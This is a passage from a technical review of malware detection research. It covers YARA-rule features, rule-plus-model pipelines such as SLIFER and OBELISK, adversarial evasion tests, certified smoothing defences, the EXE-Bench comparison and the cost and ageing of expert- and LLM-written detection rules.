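A complete rule makes a poor feature because it may match only a few files in a large collection. Gupta and colleagues therefore took rules from 22 public repositories, split them into individual strings and discarded the conditions. This gave them 19,627 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a file contains a particular string.

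Individually, these features were weak. On the EMBER training files, half of them malicious, no string classified more than about 65% correctly, and most did little better than guessing. Some occurred more often in benign files than in malware. To find a useful combination, Gupta and colleagues trained a linear model to minimise

average classification loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights).

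The second term penalizes every non-zero weight, so the model sets most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer strings. A model made of decision trees then took the remaining strings as input. It can learn combinations of strings and so partly recover the conditions that the first step discarded.

Using more than about 300 strings brought no further gain. The strings alone gave an accuracy of about 95%, compared with 96.6% for EMBER's own features. Combining the two worked better than either alone, with a relative improvement of 1.8% over EMBER's features at low false positive rates. The paper's introduction gives the rate as 0.01%, but the results describe the area under the curve up to a rate of 0.01, which is 1%. The 1% figure seems more likely, because 0.01% of the 100,000 benign test files is only ten files.

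Gupta and colleagues gave the string-selection step either all of EMBER's features or only the score of a model trained on them, and got similar results. A vendor could therefore use only the score, which needs much less computation.

Some of the selected strings were surprisingly old, including one from a rule for malware discovered in 2015, although all the malware in the dataset dates from 2018. Others were general, such as the names of Windows libraries or a query that a program can use to check whether it is running in a virtual machine.

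Gupta and colleagues did not measure robustness, which they considered outside the scope of their work. They note that attackers can subvert rules. However, they also note that features that only indicate malware suit the monotonic classifiers of Incer, Fleshman and their colleagues. Their own tree model is not monotonic, so an attacker may be able to lower its score by adding strings that are more common in benign files.

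### Removing what the rules already catch

In a product that runs its rules first, the learned model only receives files that no rule has settled. Models usually train on all available files anyway, including many that the rules would settle. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) tried removing those files from the training data.

Ponte and colleagues collected about 2,700 public rules to identify malware and the fingerprints of 2,648 Windows system files to identify harmless programs. They deleted every training file that either list recognised, including 16,329 malicious ones. They then trained two kinds of model on EMBER features of the remaining files: boosted trees and a support vector machine, which draws a smooth boundary between the two classes. At test time, the rules checked each file first, and the model classified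 only the files they did not recognise. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of model on all the files and used them without rules.

The rules alone caught 24% of the malware from the same period as the training data and, surprisingly, 34% of the malware collected three months later. The 34% is poor evidence that rules can catch malware nobody has studied yet, because all of this malware dates from 2022 or earlier and analysts had probably had time to write rules for it before the experiment.

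The rules also raised false alarms on 0.96% of the benign files from the training period and 0.89% of the later ones (89 of 10,000). Adjusting the model can't reduce this rate. Someone who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can set the model's threshold to allow 11 more false alarms on the later files, but someone who needs 0.1%, or ten files, can't use the system. Some of the flagged files were grayware, which is unwanted but not plainly malicious, so flagging them wasn't clearly a mistake. Others were legitimate Python installers.

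At a false positive rate of 1%, the boosted trees with rules detected about as much of the earlier malware as the trees trained on all the data, and more of the later malware. The support vector machine achieved the same result only at a slightly higher false positive rate. Filtering therefore reduced the amount of training data needed without reducing detection, as long as the user can accept the rules' false alarms.

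### Inserted content that sets off a rule

Ponte and colleagues then attacked each detector by inserting pieces of benign programs into malware. The systems with rules were generally harder to evade. One reason is that the attack only added content, so any pattern in the original file that a rule looked for was still there afterwards.

The other reason was an accidental interaction between the attack and one rule. Beyond a certain amount of inserted benign content, the systems with rules began to detect more of the altered files, even though such content should make malware look more harmless. Ponte and colleagues traced this to a harmless program that collects usage data. It contains strings that the rule treats as suspicious, but the rule has an exception to avoid flagging legitimate software of this kind. In simplified form, the rule is "flag if S is present, unless E is true". The attack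 copied fragments with S into the malware but did not reproduce E, so the rule flagged the result.

*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported similar accidents. The attack made a component that normally occurs once in a program appear several times, which matched a rule for a ransomware family. Some inserted pieces carried traces of tools that malware authors often use. One supposedly benign program that supplied inserted content was probably malware itself.

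In 2025, Ponte and colleagues argued that attackers could not easily predict these accidental rule matches. Scanning the benign programs beforehand does not help, because the rule does not match the whole program. An attacker would have to test the parts of every condition separately and in combination. But an attacker who has the rules can avoid most of this work by scanning the finished file and discarding it if a rule matches.

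### Rules as the first stage of a detector

SLIFER shows how much rules can contribute as one layer among several. It checks a file against about 2,700 rules, then applies MalConv and a tree model on EMBER features. Finally, it runs the file in an emulator, which imitates Windows, and classifies the resulting report. It stops as soon as any stage flags the file. Ponte and colleagues prepared altered malware that evaded the tree model, tested it on the whole system, and then repeated the test with one part removed.

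| Version of SLIFER | Detected after inserting new sections (388 files) | Detected after appending content (469 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86% | 87% |
| Without dynamic analysis | 76% | 80% |
| Without rules | 71% | 77% |

Removing the rules did more harm than removing dynamic analysis. In the first test, detection fell by 15 percentage points, or about 58 files, without the rules. Only 20 files that had matched no rule before the attack matched one afterwards, so matches that the attack introduced by accident explain at most about a third of the difference. Most of the protection presumably came from patterns that were in the malware before the attack.

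Appending content also disabled some rules by making files larger than the rules' size limit, and two files escaped every rule this way. A defender could remove such limits, but this might cause more false alarms.

Rules rank above dynamic analysis only if files that crash the emulator count as benign, as they do in SLIFER. If SLIFER counted them as malicious, it would detect 89% of the files in the first test without rules, but still only 76% without dynamic analysis. However, this would raise the false positive rate on one of the two test collections from about 6% to 26%, so few users could adopt it.

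Ponte and colleagues built OBELISK for their 2026 study of complete detectors. To limit false alarms, they first discarded every rule that flagged any of the 28,707 benign training files, which left 236. Judging from the published sizes of the training sets, these 236 rules still matched about 25% of the training malware, about the same share as the 2,700 unfiltered rules had matched in 2025. The comparison is rough because the newer collection included more recent rules, but it suggests that a small set of precise rules can catch most of the malware that a much larger set catches. On the test files, the rules raised a negligible number of false alarms.

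Files that match no rule, and are not on a list of known Windows files, go to a tree model on EMBER features. In most versions of OBELISK, this model can settle a file either way. It estimates the probability p that the file is malicious and compares it with two thresholds:

- if p ≤ δ, the file is benign;
- if p ≥ 1 − δ, the file is malicious;
- otherwise, the file goes to the emulator, and a model of its behaviour decides.

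With the largest δ that Ponte and colleagues tried, 0.037, only files with probabilities between 3.7% and 96.3% need emulation, which takes about eight seconds per file. A standard version emulates every file that the earlier stages have not flagged, including almost all benign files, and takes at least four seconds per file on average. Most of the other versions are about ten times faster.

### When the attacker has the rules

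Ponte and colleagues attacked OBELISK under different assumptions about what the attacker knows. An attacker who knew the rules avoided inserting anything that would trigger one. Attackers could realistically learn the rules, since antivirus products often store them on the customer's machine, where they can be extracted.

When the rules were secret, they stopped about 75% of attacks on the standard version, whether or not the attacker had a copy of the tree model. They stopped about 25% when the attacker knew them, which is close to the share of training malware they matched without any attack. The rules therefore seem to keep roughly their ordinary detection rate against an informed attacker, but lose the extra protection that came from attackers triggering them by accident.

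The 75% probably overstates that extra protection. Ponte and colleagues made several altered versions of each file and counted the attack as successful if any version evaded the whole system. One set of versions used content from Windows' own files and never triggered a rule, so the rules can't have stopped every version of three-quarters of the files. The figure apparently includes files for which a later stage had to stop the versions that the rules missed. Likewise, the drop to 25% does not mean that half the attacks got through once the rules were known. Evasion of the complete system did increase with the attacker's knowledge, though.

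All these attacks were prepared against the early stages, or a substitute for them, and then tested on the complete system. An attacker who could optimise against the complete system would do at least as well. Ponte and colleagues did not try this because each trial would have meant waiting for the emulator.

### Does filtered training make a detector safer?

In the 2025 study, a system trained on filtered data resisted attacks better. OBELISK's results seem to contradict this, since its least robust versions were trained on the least data. The two studies differ mainly in what they compared.

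In 2025, Ponte and colleagues compared a filtered model behind rules with an unfiltered model that had no rules. The filtered system did better, and they attribute this to the rules, which kept matching after the attack. But the advantage could also come from the filtering, or from both, since they did not test an unfiltered model behind the same rules.

All versions of OBELISK use the same rules, so they differ only in their training data and thresholds:

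| Version | Files used to train the static model | Reports used to train the dynamic model | Can the static model clear a file as benign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100,212 | 67,611 | No |
| OBV1 | 100,212 | 67,611 | Yes |
| OBV2 | 79,319 | 67,611 | Yes |
| OBV3 | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461, depending on δ | Yes |

The standard version was the most robust against almost every attacker. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, and OBV3 was last. The only difference between OBV1 and OBV2 is that OBV2's static model did not train on files that the rules or the list of Windows files had already classified. This filtering, of the kind used in the 2025 study, removed about a fifth of the files and seems to have made little difference to robustness.

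The clearest loss came from a kind of filtering that the 2025 study did not try. OBV3's dynamic model trained only on files that the static model was uncertain about. With the largest δ, this left 5% of the reports, and the model stopped almost none of the attacks that had passed the first two stages. This is probably because the attacks change a file's appearance but not its behaviour. Malware that the static model confidently recognised before an attack behaves the same afterwards, but OBV3 had removed reports of such malware from the dynamic model's training.

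Letting the static model clear files as benign adds another weakness. An attacker who lowers a file's malware probability below δ avoids dynamic analysis, whereas the standard version would still send the file to the emulator. A larger δ makes this easier, but OBV1, OBV2 and OBV3 were all most robust at intermediate values rather than the smallest ones.

The tests also differed. The attacker in the 2025 study did not try to avoid triggering the rules, which favoured the systems that had them. OBELISK was tested against informed attackers as well, and its results are for the most successful version of each attack.

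Together, the studies suggest that a defender can save training time by leaving files that the rules catch out of the training set, but should not expect this to make the model more robust. If an attacker disables a rule, the malware it would have caught reaches a model that has never trained on malware of that kind, a risk that neither study isolated.

The version of OBV3 trained on the fewest reports still detected about 96% of unmodified malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, so ordinary tests would not reveal the damage from more drastic filtering. Ponte and colleagues recommend the standard version where robustness matters most and users can wait several seconds for a verdict.

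### Language models with a knowledge base

A rule matches only the patterns its author wrote down. Some work from 2026 instead gives a language model a collection of expert knowledge to consult while examining a program. Analysts can extend the collection without retraining the model.

Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, describes a system called MAGMA that works in this way:

1. It translates a Windows program back into processor instructions and into code that resembles the programming language C.
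2. It selects five of the program's more complex functions and looks up the most similar functions in a knowledge base built from labelled programs.
3. A language model judges the evidence five times, with some randomness, and votes "malicious" or "benign" each time.
4. The system combines the votes with the similarity of the retrieved functions. If the votes conflict too much, as in a three-to-two split, it refers the program to an analyst.

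MAGMA classified 98.4% of test programs correctly, compared with 79.7% for the language model without the knowledge base. Looking up similar functions without a language model gave 95.8%, so most of the benefit came from the knowledge base. Adding the language model raised accuracy by 2.6 points and increased the time per program from 4.5 to 42 seconds. Karbab used a fairly small model that runs on local hardware, and a stronger one might depend less on the knowledge base.

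Karbab describes an attacker who repeatedly probes the system and rewrites parts of the program, but did not run such an attack. The 4.2 percentage point gain that the paper claims "against evasion attempts" equals the difference between MAGMA and MalConv on the ordinary test set (98.4% against 94.2%). The test programs were also unpacked, which removes one of the most common ways of hiding code.

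MAGMA's scoring formula could misclassify unfamiliar malware as benign. The system multiplies the share of malicious votes by the similarity of the retrieved functions, and treats a score below 0.40 as benign if the votes agree. If all five votes were "malicious" but the similarity was only 0.35, the score would be 0.35 and the verdict benign. In the experiments, the system ignored functions with a similarity below 0.70, so this exact case should not arise. But with that cutoff, a thoroughly rewritten program might have no matches at all, and an adaptive attacker would try to produce such a program. Karbab also acknowledges that adding large amounts of junk code could dilute the retrieved evidence.

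Other systems use reference knowledge to interpret behaviour. *Malaika* (2026) first finds suspicious behaviour in an app's code, then uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to help describe it in standard terms. This makes the explanation easier for an analyst to check, but does not in itself make the behaviour harder to hide.

More knowledge can also make the output worse. Ng (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, had several language models explain VirusTotal reports with and without retrieved security knowledge. The retrieved knowledge often lowered the quality of the explanations because it was generic or only loosely related to the file. This does not contradict MAGMA's gain in accuracy, since Ng assessed explanations rather than verdicts. But it suggests that a knowledge base helps only when retrieval finds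 relevant entries, and MAGMA's retrieval depends on code that the attacker can change.

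## Comparing robustness with and without expert input

Most tests so far have compared a defence with its own undefended version, and each used different files and attacks. *EXE-Bench*, published in July 2026, ranks Windows detectors under the same conditions. The detector that uses experts' features came first, but it was the only one of its kind in the ranking.

### Thirty detectors on the same files

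The researchers trained 30 static detectors on about 600,000 of EMBER's files. One uses boosted trees with EMBER's engineered features. Five, including MalConv, are neural networks that learn from a file's bytes. The other 24 are versions of four of these networks with a defence called smoothing, explained below.

Each detector gets four scores from 0 to 1, and its rank depends on their average:

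- Detection is the F1 score on files from the same period as the training data.
- Drift is the average F1 score on about 43,500 files dated 2019 to 2022, at least a year after the training data.
- Robustness reflects how much malware the detector still catches as attacks make larger changes.
- Speed is e^(−t), where t is the average time per file in seconds without a graphics processor.

To measure robustness, the researchers altered 5,000 programs that were not packed. The attacks rewrote the DOS header, inserted content after the headers or added sections from benign programs. The largest changes were several megabytes, and each attack could query a detector up to 500 times. The robustness score is the area under the curve of detection rate against the number of bytes changed, scaled so that a detector that catches everything scores 1.

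| Detector | Input | Detection | Drift | Robustness | Speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | First 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | First 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | File drawn as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
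| AvastConv | First 500 KB | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

MalConv did as well as the trees on ordinary files from the training period. The trees did better only on newer files and under attack. The trees were slower because they need features extracted from each file first, but their speed score of 0.87 still means only about 0.14 seconds per file. Once the features exist, retraining the trees takes four minutes, compared with almost 20 hours for MalConv.

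The drift scores are less certain than the others. The researchers dated the newer files by a timestamp inside each file, which malware authors can forge. Over 40% of those files also fall in the last of the ten periods.

BBDnn probably only appears robust. The researchers warn that sections added by an attack may lie beyond the first 100 KB of the file, which is all the network reads. BBDnn outperformed the trees only after attacks had inserted a few megabytes, as one would expect if most of that content fell outside its window. The smoothed versions of BBDnn also fit this explanation, with robustness scores from 0.45 to 0.62, while no smoothed version of another network scored above 0.19. A detector with a short window also misses any malicious content further into the file, so this is not a defence that a vendor should copy.

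Because the ranking includes no neural network trained on EMBER features, it doesn't separate the effect of the features from that of the trees. In the experiment by Gimenez and colleagues, such a network resisted slightly more attacks than boosted trees, so the features probably matter more than the type of model.

*EXE-Bench* also tests expert knowledge only as features. It includes neither a monotonic classifier nor a combination of rules and models such as OBELISK, which Ponte and colleagues assessed separately for accuracy, cost and robustness. *EXE-Bench* leaves out adversarial training because it was too slow. The fastest published method for raw bytes had needed 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files.

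### Smoothing and the size of its guarantees

Randomised smoothing needs almost no knowledge of file formats. The detector makes many randomly altered copies of a file, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, one can prove statistically that no change below a certain size could reverse it. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) creates the copies by deleting random bytes, and its guarantee covers bytes that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Its certified accuracy (the share of files it provably still classifies correctly) is 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes, but common attacks insert thousands of bytes.

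A variant without randomness gives much larger guarantees. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, cut a file into chunks of, say, 512 bytes and let a network vote on each chunk separately. If an attacker changes one continuous block of p bytes and each chunk has z bytes, the change can affect at most

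Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Inserted content can add Δ benign votes. Overwritten content can also remove Δ malicious votes, so it counts twice. With m malicious and b benign votes, the verdict is therefore safe if

m ≥ b + Δ for an insertion, or m ≥ b + 2Δ for overwriting.

Suppose a 102,400-byte file has 200 chunks of 512 bytes, of which 160 vote "malicious" and 40 "benign", a margin of 120 votes. An attacker can insert up to 119 × 512 = 60,928 bytes in one place, or overwrite 59 × 512 = 30,208 bytes, without changing the verdict.

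The guarantee depends on how many separate places are changed as well as how many bytes, because the extra 1 in the formula applies to each block. Thirty separate one-byte changes use up as much of the margin as overwriting 30,208 consecutive bytes. The guarantee is therefore weak against small edits scattered through a program's code, which Gibert and colleagues did not test.

The method still needs a little expert knowledge. Content inserted near the start of a file would shift everything after it into different chunks. Gibert and colleagues prevent this by finding the headers and sections and padding each to a whole number of chunks before the vote.

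The table shows certified accuracy for MalConv with 512-byte chunks.

| Size of the change, relative to the file | Overwriting | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |

Certified accuracy falls to 43.1% when insertions equal 90% of the file's size and to zero at 100%, because an attacker who doubles the file's size can outvote the original content. A monotonic classifier with suitable features resists additions of any size, but it does not protect against overwriting.

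Chunk voting detected 85.2% of 500 malicious files modified by an attack that combined four kinds of change, compared with 66.0% for random deletion and 33.0% for ordinary MalConv. Accuracy on unmodified files was about one percentage point lower with chunk voting than without it.

*EXE-Bench* found the opposite. MalConv with fixed-size chunks had a robustness score of 0.11, compared with 0.18 for ordinary MalConv. The most likely explanation is the size of the attacks. *EXE-Bench* inserted up to several megabytes, whereas Gibert and colleagues used files of at most 1 MB and capped the injected benign content in proportion to the file's size. *EXE-Bench* also seems to have used chunks of 32,768 bytes, which leave a small file with very few votes. It suggests that chunks filled with content from benign programs voted "benign".

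The two results are compatible, because the guarantee never covered changes that large. Gimenez and colleagues object to smoothing for a similar reason, since malware attackers have little need to keep their changes small.

Chunk voting is at least fast, because each chunk is short. Methods that use random copies took roughly two to five seconds per file in *EXE-Bench*, even with only 100 copies. Calculating guarantees for random deletion would have required about 4,000 copies per file.

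Smoothing can also work on engineered features. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) divides EMBER's features into groups of about 50. Its detector makes 50 copies of a file's features, sets some groups in each copy to zero at random, adds noise to some of the remaining features and takes a vote across the copies. With 40% of the groups disturbed in ordinary test files, it detected 99.6% of malware, compared with 87.0% for an undefended model. Without the disturbance, both detected about 99.8%.

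These figures are weak evidence about evasion because the disturbance was random, not chosen to defeat the detector. Giri and colleagues also rewrote real malware with a tool that changes a program's code but not its function. The undefended model still detected 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one 99.86%, so the rewriting was a very weak attack.

The guarantee also covers only very small changes in practice, up to a distance of 0.23 in the feature vector in the paper's worked example. If a feature is a plain count, such as the number of imports, adding one import moves the vector by 1, more than four times that distance. The proof has a further problem, because its formula for the distance assumes noise on every feature, whereas this method adds noise to only some features and sets others to zero.

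### Detection under attack

A low attack success rate does not mean that a detector catches much malware. If D is the detection rate without an attack and A is the attack success rate, the share of malware that the detector catches under attack is

D × (1 − A).

A detector that normally catches 95% of malware, but misses 90% of those samples when attackers modify them, catches 9.5% under attack (0.95 × 0.10), which is less than a detector that catches 60% and is never evaded.

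Which detector is better depends on how much malware attackers modify. If they modify a share q of it, the detection rate is D × (1 − qA), where D is the detection rate on unmodified malware and A is the fraction of otherwise detected samples that evade detection once modified. The first detector then catches 95% × (1 − 0.9q) of malware, which equals the second detector's 60% when q is about 0.41. A vendor should prefer the first detector if attackers modify less than about 41% of malware, and the second if they modify more.

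In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a Windows detector that adapts to new malware every month. They attacked it by rewriting programs without changing what the programs do. They then tried two forms of adversarial training, one using attacked versions of recent malware only and the other also using attacked versions of older malware.

| Version | Attack success rate | Loss of ordinary detection |
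|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13% | none |
| Recent malware attacked | 5.1% | up to 4 points |
| Recent and older malware attacked | 3.2% | 32 to 44 points |

The third version would be no better under attack than the undefended detector at any starting detection rate, even though it has the lowest attack success rate. If the undefended detector caught 90% of unmodified malware, it would catch 78% under attack, compared with at least 82% for the second version and at most 56% for the third. The third version also took 77 times as long to train as the undefended detector.

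These combined figures are approximate because Li and colleagues measured attack success only on malware that all nine of their detectors had caught beforehand, between 54 and 541 files per test. This restriction makes the comparison fairer by testing every detector on the same files. Without it, a detector that catches only the most obvious malware would be attacked only on files that are hard to disguise, and would look more robust than it is. But the shared files are mostly easy to detect, so the attack results need to be read alongside ordinary detection rates.

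### What a fair test needs

Detectors also need similar false positive rates to be comparable, because one that flags every file has a detection rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025), the false positive rates of the Android detectors ranged from 2.2% to 10.6%. PAD-SMA, the hardest to evade when changes were unlimited, wrongly flagged 10.4% of benign apps, compared with 3.1% for an undefended network. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing detectors at fixed false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. *EXE-Bench* sets a rate of 1% for its six unsmoothed detectors, but not for its 24 smoothed ones, because doing so would have interfered with their guarantees.

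A robustness test also needs an attacker who knows about the defence. PAD-SMA combines adversarial training with a second model that looks for altered apps. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked only the main model, 3.32% of the malware evaded the whole system. When they adapted the same attack to account for the second model, 94.56% did. An earlier evaluation with 15 other attacks had found evasion rates below 17%, so testing against many attacks can still miss a serious weakness.

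Files altered to evade one detector are a poor test of another. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, modified malware to evade MalConv, whose detection rate fell from 80% to 38%. On the same files, the detection rate of a random forest that used some of EMBER's features fell only from 77% to 74%. When they attacked the forest directly, using a smaller set of files, its detection rate fell from 60% to 46%. The attacks transferred from MalConv had made the forest look much safer than it was. *EXE-Bench* used only transferred attacks against the smoothed detectors because direct ones would have taken too much computing. That should have favoured the smoothed detectors, so the trees' lead over them is more convincing.

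Limiting how long an attack runs can distort its measured success rate in either direction. Salman and colleagues allowed at most three hours or 20 rounds per file and discarded files on which the attack had not finished, which left only 34% of the malware for the random forest. Some of the discarded files might have evaded detection with more time, while others might never have done so. A fair test would count every file and extend the attack until its success rate stops rising.

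Tests should also use changes that an attacker can make to a program without breaking it. Li and colleagues found that a standard gradient attack in feature space, which alters the detector's input directly, evaded the undefended detector every time. The attack on real files succeeded 13% of the time. Defences trained against the gradient attack gave no consistent protection against the attack on real files, and those trained on real files failed completely against the gradient attack. Testing in feature space can therefore lead to the wrong choice of defence as well as a wrong estimate of its robustness.

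Finally, a defence must be implemented correctly for tests of it to be valid. Gibert and colleagues left non-negative MalConv out of their comparison because they could not reproduce it. They report that the version supplied for a public evasion contest was faulty because it had separate "benign" and "malicious" outputs and compared them using the softmax function. Non-negative weights stop either output from falling when content is added, but the benign output can still rise faster than the malicious one. The guarantee therefore did not apply to that version, and evading it is not evidence against the guarantee.

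## The cost of making and maintaining expert knowledge

The comparisons so far leave out the time that experts spend. When Ponte and colleagues added up the resources used to build OBELISK, they counted the computing time for extracting features, running the emulator and training both models. They left out the work of writing its 236 rules, because counting it would have meant estimating how many days reverse engineers had spent on them.

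### Analyst time

Measurements of rule-writing time are rare. Raff, Zak and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering*, recorded how long three analysts took to write YARA rules for 24 malware families that the security company Elastic needed to detect. The table counts a rule as usable if it matched some of the family and wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of benign files, Elastic's limit.

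| Analyst | Families attempted | Average time per family | Usable rules | Estimated saving with AutoYara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at least five years' experience | 17 | 10 minutes | 17 | 100% |
| B, at least five years' experience | 11 | 29 minutes | 7 | 44% |
| C, at least two years' experience, new to YARA | 24 | 27 minutes | 18 | 86% |

Failed attempts took up much of the time. Analyst B spent 218 of 318 minutes on four families without producing a usable rule. For one of them, B spent 78 minutes on a rule that flagged 11.8% of benign files. A and B never got to some families because more urgent work came up. An expert may need hours or even weeks to work out what a single file of difficult malware does.

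Raff and colleagues built AutoYara, which drafts YARA rules automatically. It finds byte sequences that several files in a malware family share and discards those that are common in a reference collection of 600,000 files. It then groups the remaining sequences by the files they occur in. A new file matches the rule if it contains enough of the sequences in a group. AutoYara usually took one or two minutes per family, and Raff and colleagues judged its rules useful for 21 of the 24 families.

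The savings in the table are estimates, because the analysts did not use AutoYara for this work. Each figure is the share of an analyst's time spent on families for which AutoYara also produced a rule. This assumes that AutoYara's rule could have replaced the analyst's, but for 10 of analyst A's 17 families, it matched less of the malware than the analyst's rule did. For the Baofa family, AutoYara's rule matched 14% of the files, while the analyst's matched 86%.

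A person with one course in reverse engineering then spent a minute or two editing each of six AutoYara rules. The Baofa rule went from 14% to 50%, and two others reached 100%. AutoYara may therefore be most useful for writing first drafts, which people must be able to read in order to edit. *AutoPYara* (2026), which presents a later generator, stresses that a rule's complexity affects its practical usefulness. Packing still defeats AutoYara, so analysts would have to handle much of the hardest malware themselves.

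### Rules written by language models

Language models can now draft rules too, but someone still has to check them. In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) had a model write rules from the code and descriptions of malicious software packages. A compiler checked each rule and returned any errors to the model, which then revised the rule. The resulting 763 rules found 91.8% of the malicious packages, with a precision of 85.2%.

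A rule that compiles can still flag legitimate packages. The collection had 1,633 malicious packages and 500 legitimate ones. If both figures refer to the whole collection, the rules wrongly flagged about 260 of the 500 legitimate packages.

*Beyond the Syntax* (2026) counted obvious fabrications in network intrusion detection rules written by language models, such as addresses or vulnerabilities unrelated to the material the model received. When the models had no example of the attack code, almost all of them made such mistakes in at most 10% of their rules, and several made none. Finding subtler errors required human experts. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) found that a model's rules for detecting malicious email were about as brittle as human ones but covered a narrower range of messages.

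The most thorough check is in *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), which gave sandbox reports to Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for a verdict on each report, the model flagged 96.2% of malware but also 8.8% of benign programs. It flagged one program partly for changing the computer's internet proxy settings. When Saul and colleagues turned this criterion into a rule, it matched 2.3% of their benign programs.

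Saul and colleagues therefore had the model write rules and tested every one. The model produced 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs. They kept the 8,648 that ran properly, matched the program they came from and raised no false alarms on 7,006 benign programs. They then grouped rules with similar names, since many described the same behaviour. The next table shows averages over the following 12 months of a public dataset from 2019 and 2020.

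| Detector | Malware detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Behaviour rules, with the model judging doubtful files | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| The same trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident (a vote between trees, rules and model) | 96.4% | 0.03% |

None of the rules raised a false alarm in the check, but together they later flagged 1.6% of benign programs. Such a check cannot reliably catch rare errors, because a rule that wrongly flags one benign program in 10,000 has about an even chance of passing a test on 7,006. The false alarms from thousands of such rules add up. The second version addresses this by asking the language model about any file that matches only one to six groups of rules.

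The language model's training data may have included the old malware. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with malware from 2026, and the new rules detected 93.9% of 589 test files. They could not collect new benign programs, so the false positive rates are less certain. The method also automates only the writing of rules, and still requires malware that experts have labelled and a good collection of benign software.

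### How rules age

Rules need regular revision. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) traced the history of two public collections, Sigma and Splunk Security Content, whose rules search system logs for suspicious activity. Maintainers changed the logic of about 56% of the rules at least once, and changed half of those two or more times. The median time to the first change was 60 days in Sigma and 148 days in Splunk's collection.

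According to a summary of the same research in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), maintainers revise roughly a third of the rules back and forth between catching more and suppressing false alarms. When they reversed a change, they typically did so within five days, but this figure leaves out every exception that nobody removed. An attacker may be able to evade a rule by making malware fit one of its exceptions.

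Public YARA rules seem to get less attention. For *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026) collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 GitHub repositories. Only about 94,400 were distinct. Half of the repositories had gone at least 782 days without an update. The median delay between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in another repository was 4.2 years.

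That delay does not measure how fast rules lose value, since a new repository may copy an old rule that still works. Copying is still a problem, because corrections to the original do not reach the copies. One shared rule looks for base64, a common way of writing data as text. It raised 1,337 false alarms in tests on 2,000 benign programs. The shared rules averaged 99 out of 100 on an automatic check of how well they were written, so a high score on such a check is little evidence that a rule works.

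The first public rule for a malware family can also come late. A rule for the WannaCry ransomware appeared on the day the malware became public, but Emotet had been public for 1,236 days before its first rule appeared, and QakBot for 4,589. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues dated the rules by file names and maintainers' notes on GitHub, so they may have missed earlier rules under other names or in private collections.

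There is little direct evidence of how quickly a rule stops matching new malware. The public rules that Ponte and colleagues tested in 2025 matched at least as much malware after three months as before, but the rules were probably newer than the malware in both periods.

### How features age

A detector with a fixed list of features can't use anything missing from the list. In the Android data of Herzog and colleagues, 85% of the strings in the test period were new, so a list fixed before then would not include them. If two apps differ only in strings missing from the list, the detector receives the same input for both and must give the same verdict.

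Lists of component names and web addresses go out of date faster than lists of Android permissions, because any developer can invent a component name or register a web address, whereas the operating system defines a finite set of permissions. Feature hashing gives every new string a slot, but that slot either has no useful weight or has one that the detector learned from an unrelated string. Grouping related functions, as APIGraph does, helps with new functions, but component names and web addresses lack the structure that this grouping needs.

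Experts' choice of feature categories seems to stay useful for longer than what a model learns from those features. When Incer and colleagues retrained their monotonic classifier on newer data with the same feature categories, it detected as much malware in June 2014 as it had in March 2013. Without retraining, its detection rate fell by 13 percentage points, and its false positive rate had already reached 9% in a February 2014 test.

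Detectors trained on EMBER's features also get worse over time. The decision trees that Saul and colleagues trained on malware up to September 2019 did well for eight months, but after a year their F1 had fallen from 0.975 to about 0.91. Retraining them each month with correct labels for 1% of the previous month's files prevented much of the decline. The feature definitions last longer but still need occasional revision, and Joyce and colleagues published the third version with EMBER2024.

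The behaviour rules held steady without any new labels. For malware families already in the training data, the trees missed less than 5% in most of the early months and about 15% in the last two. The rules, with the language model judging doubtful files, missed between 3% and 7% throughout. Saul and colleagues think this is because malware's techniques change more slowly than its files. However, the rules need a sandbox report for every program, which can take five minutes or more, and they miss malware that crashes or hides its behaviour in the sandbox.

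### When malware carries a trusted signature

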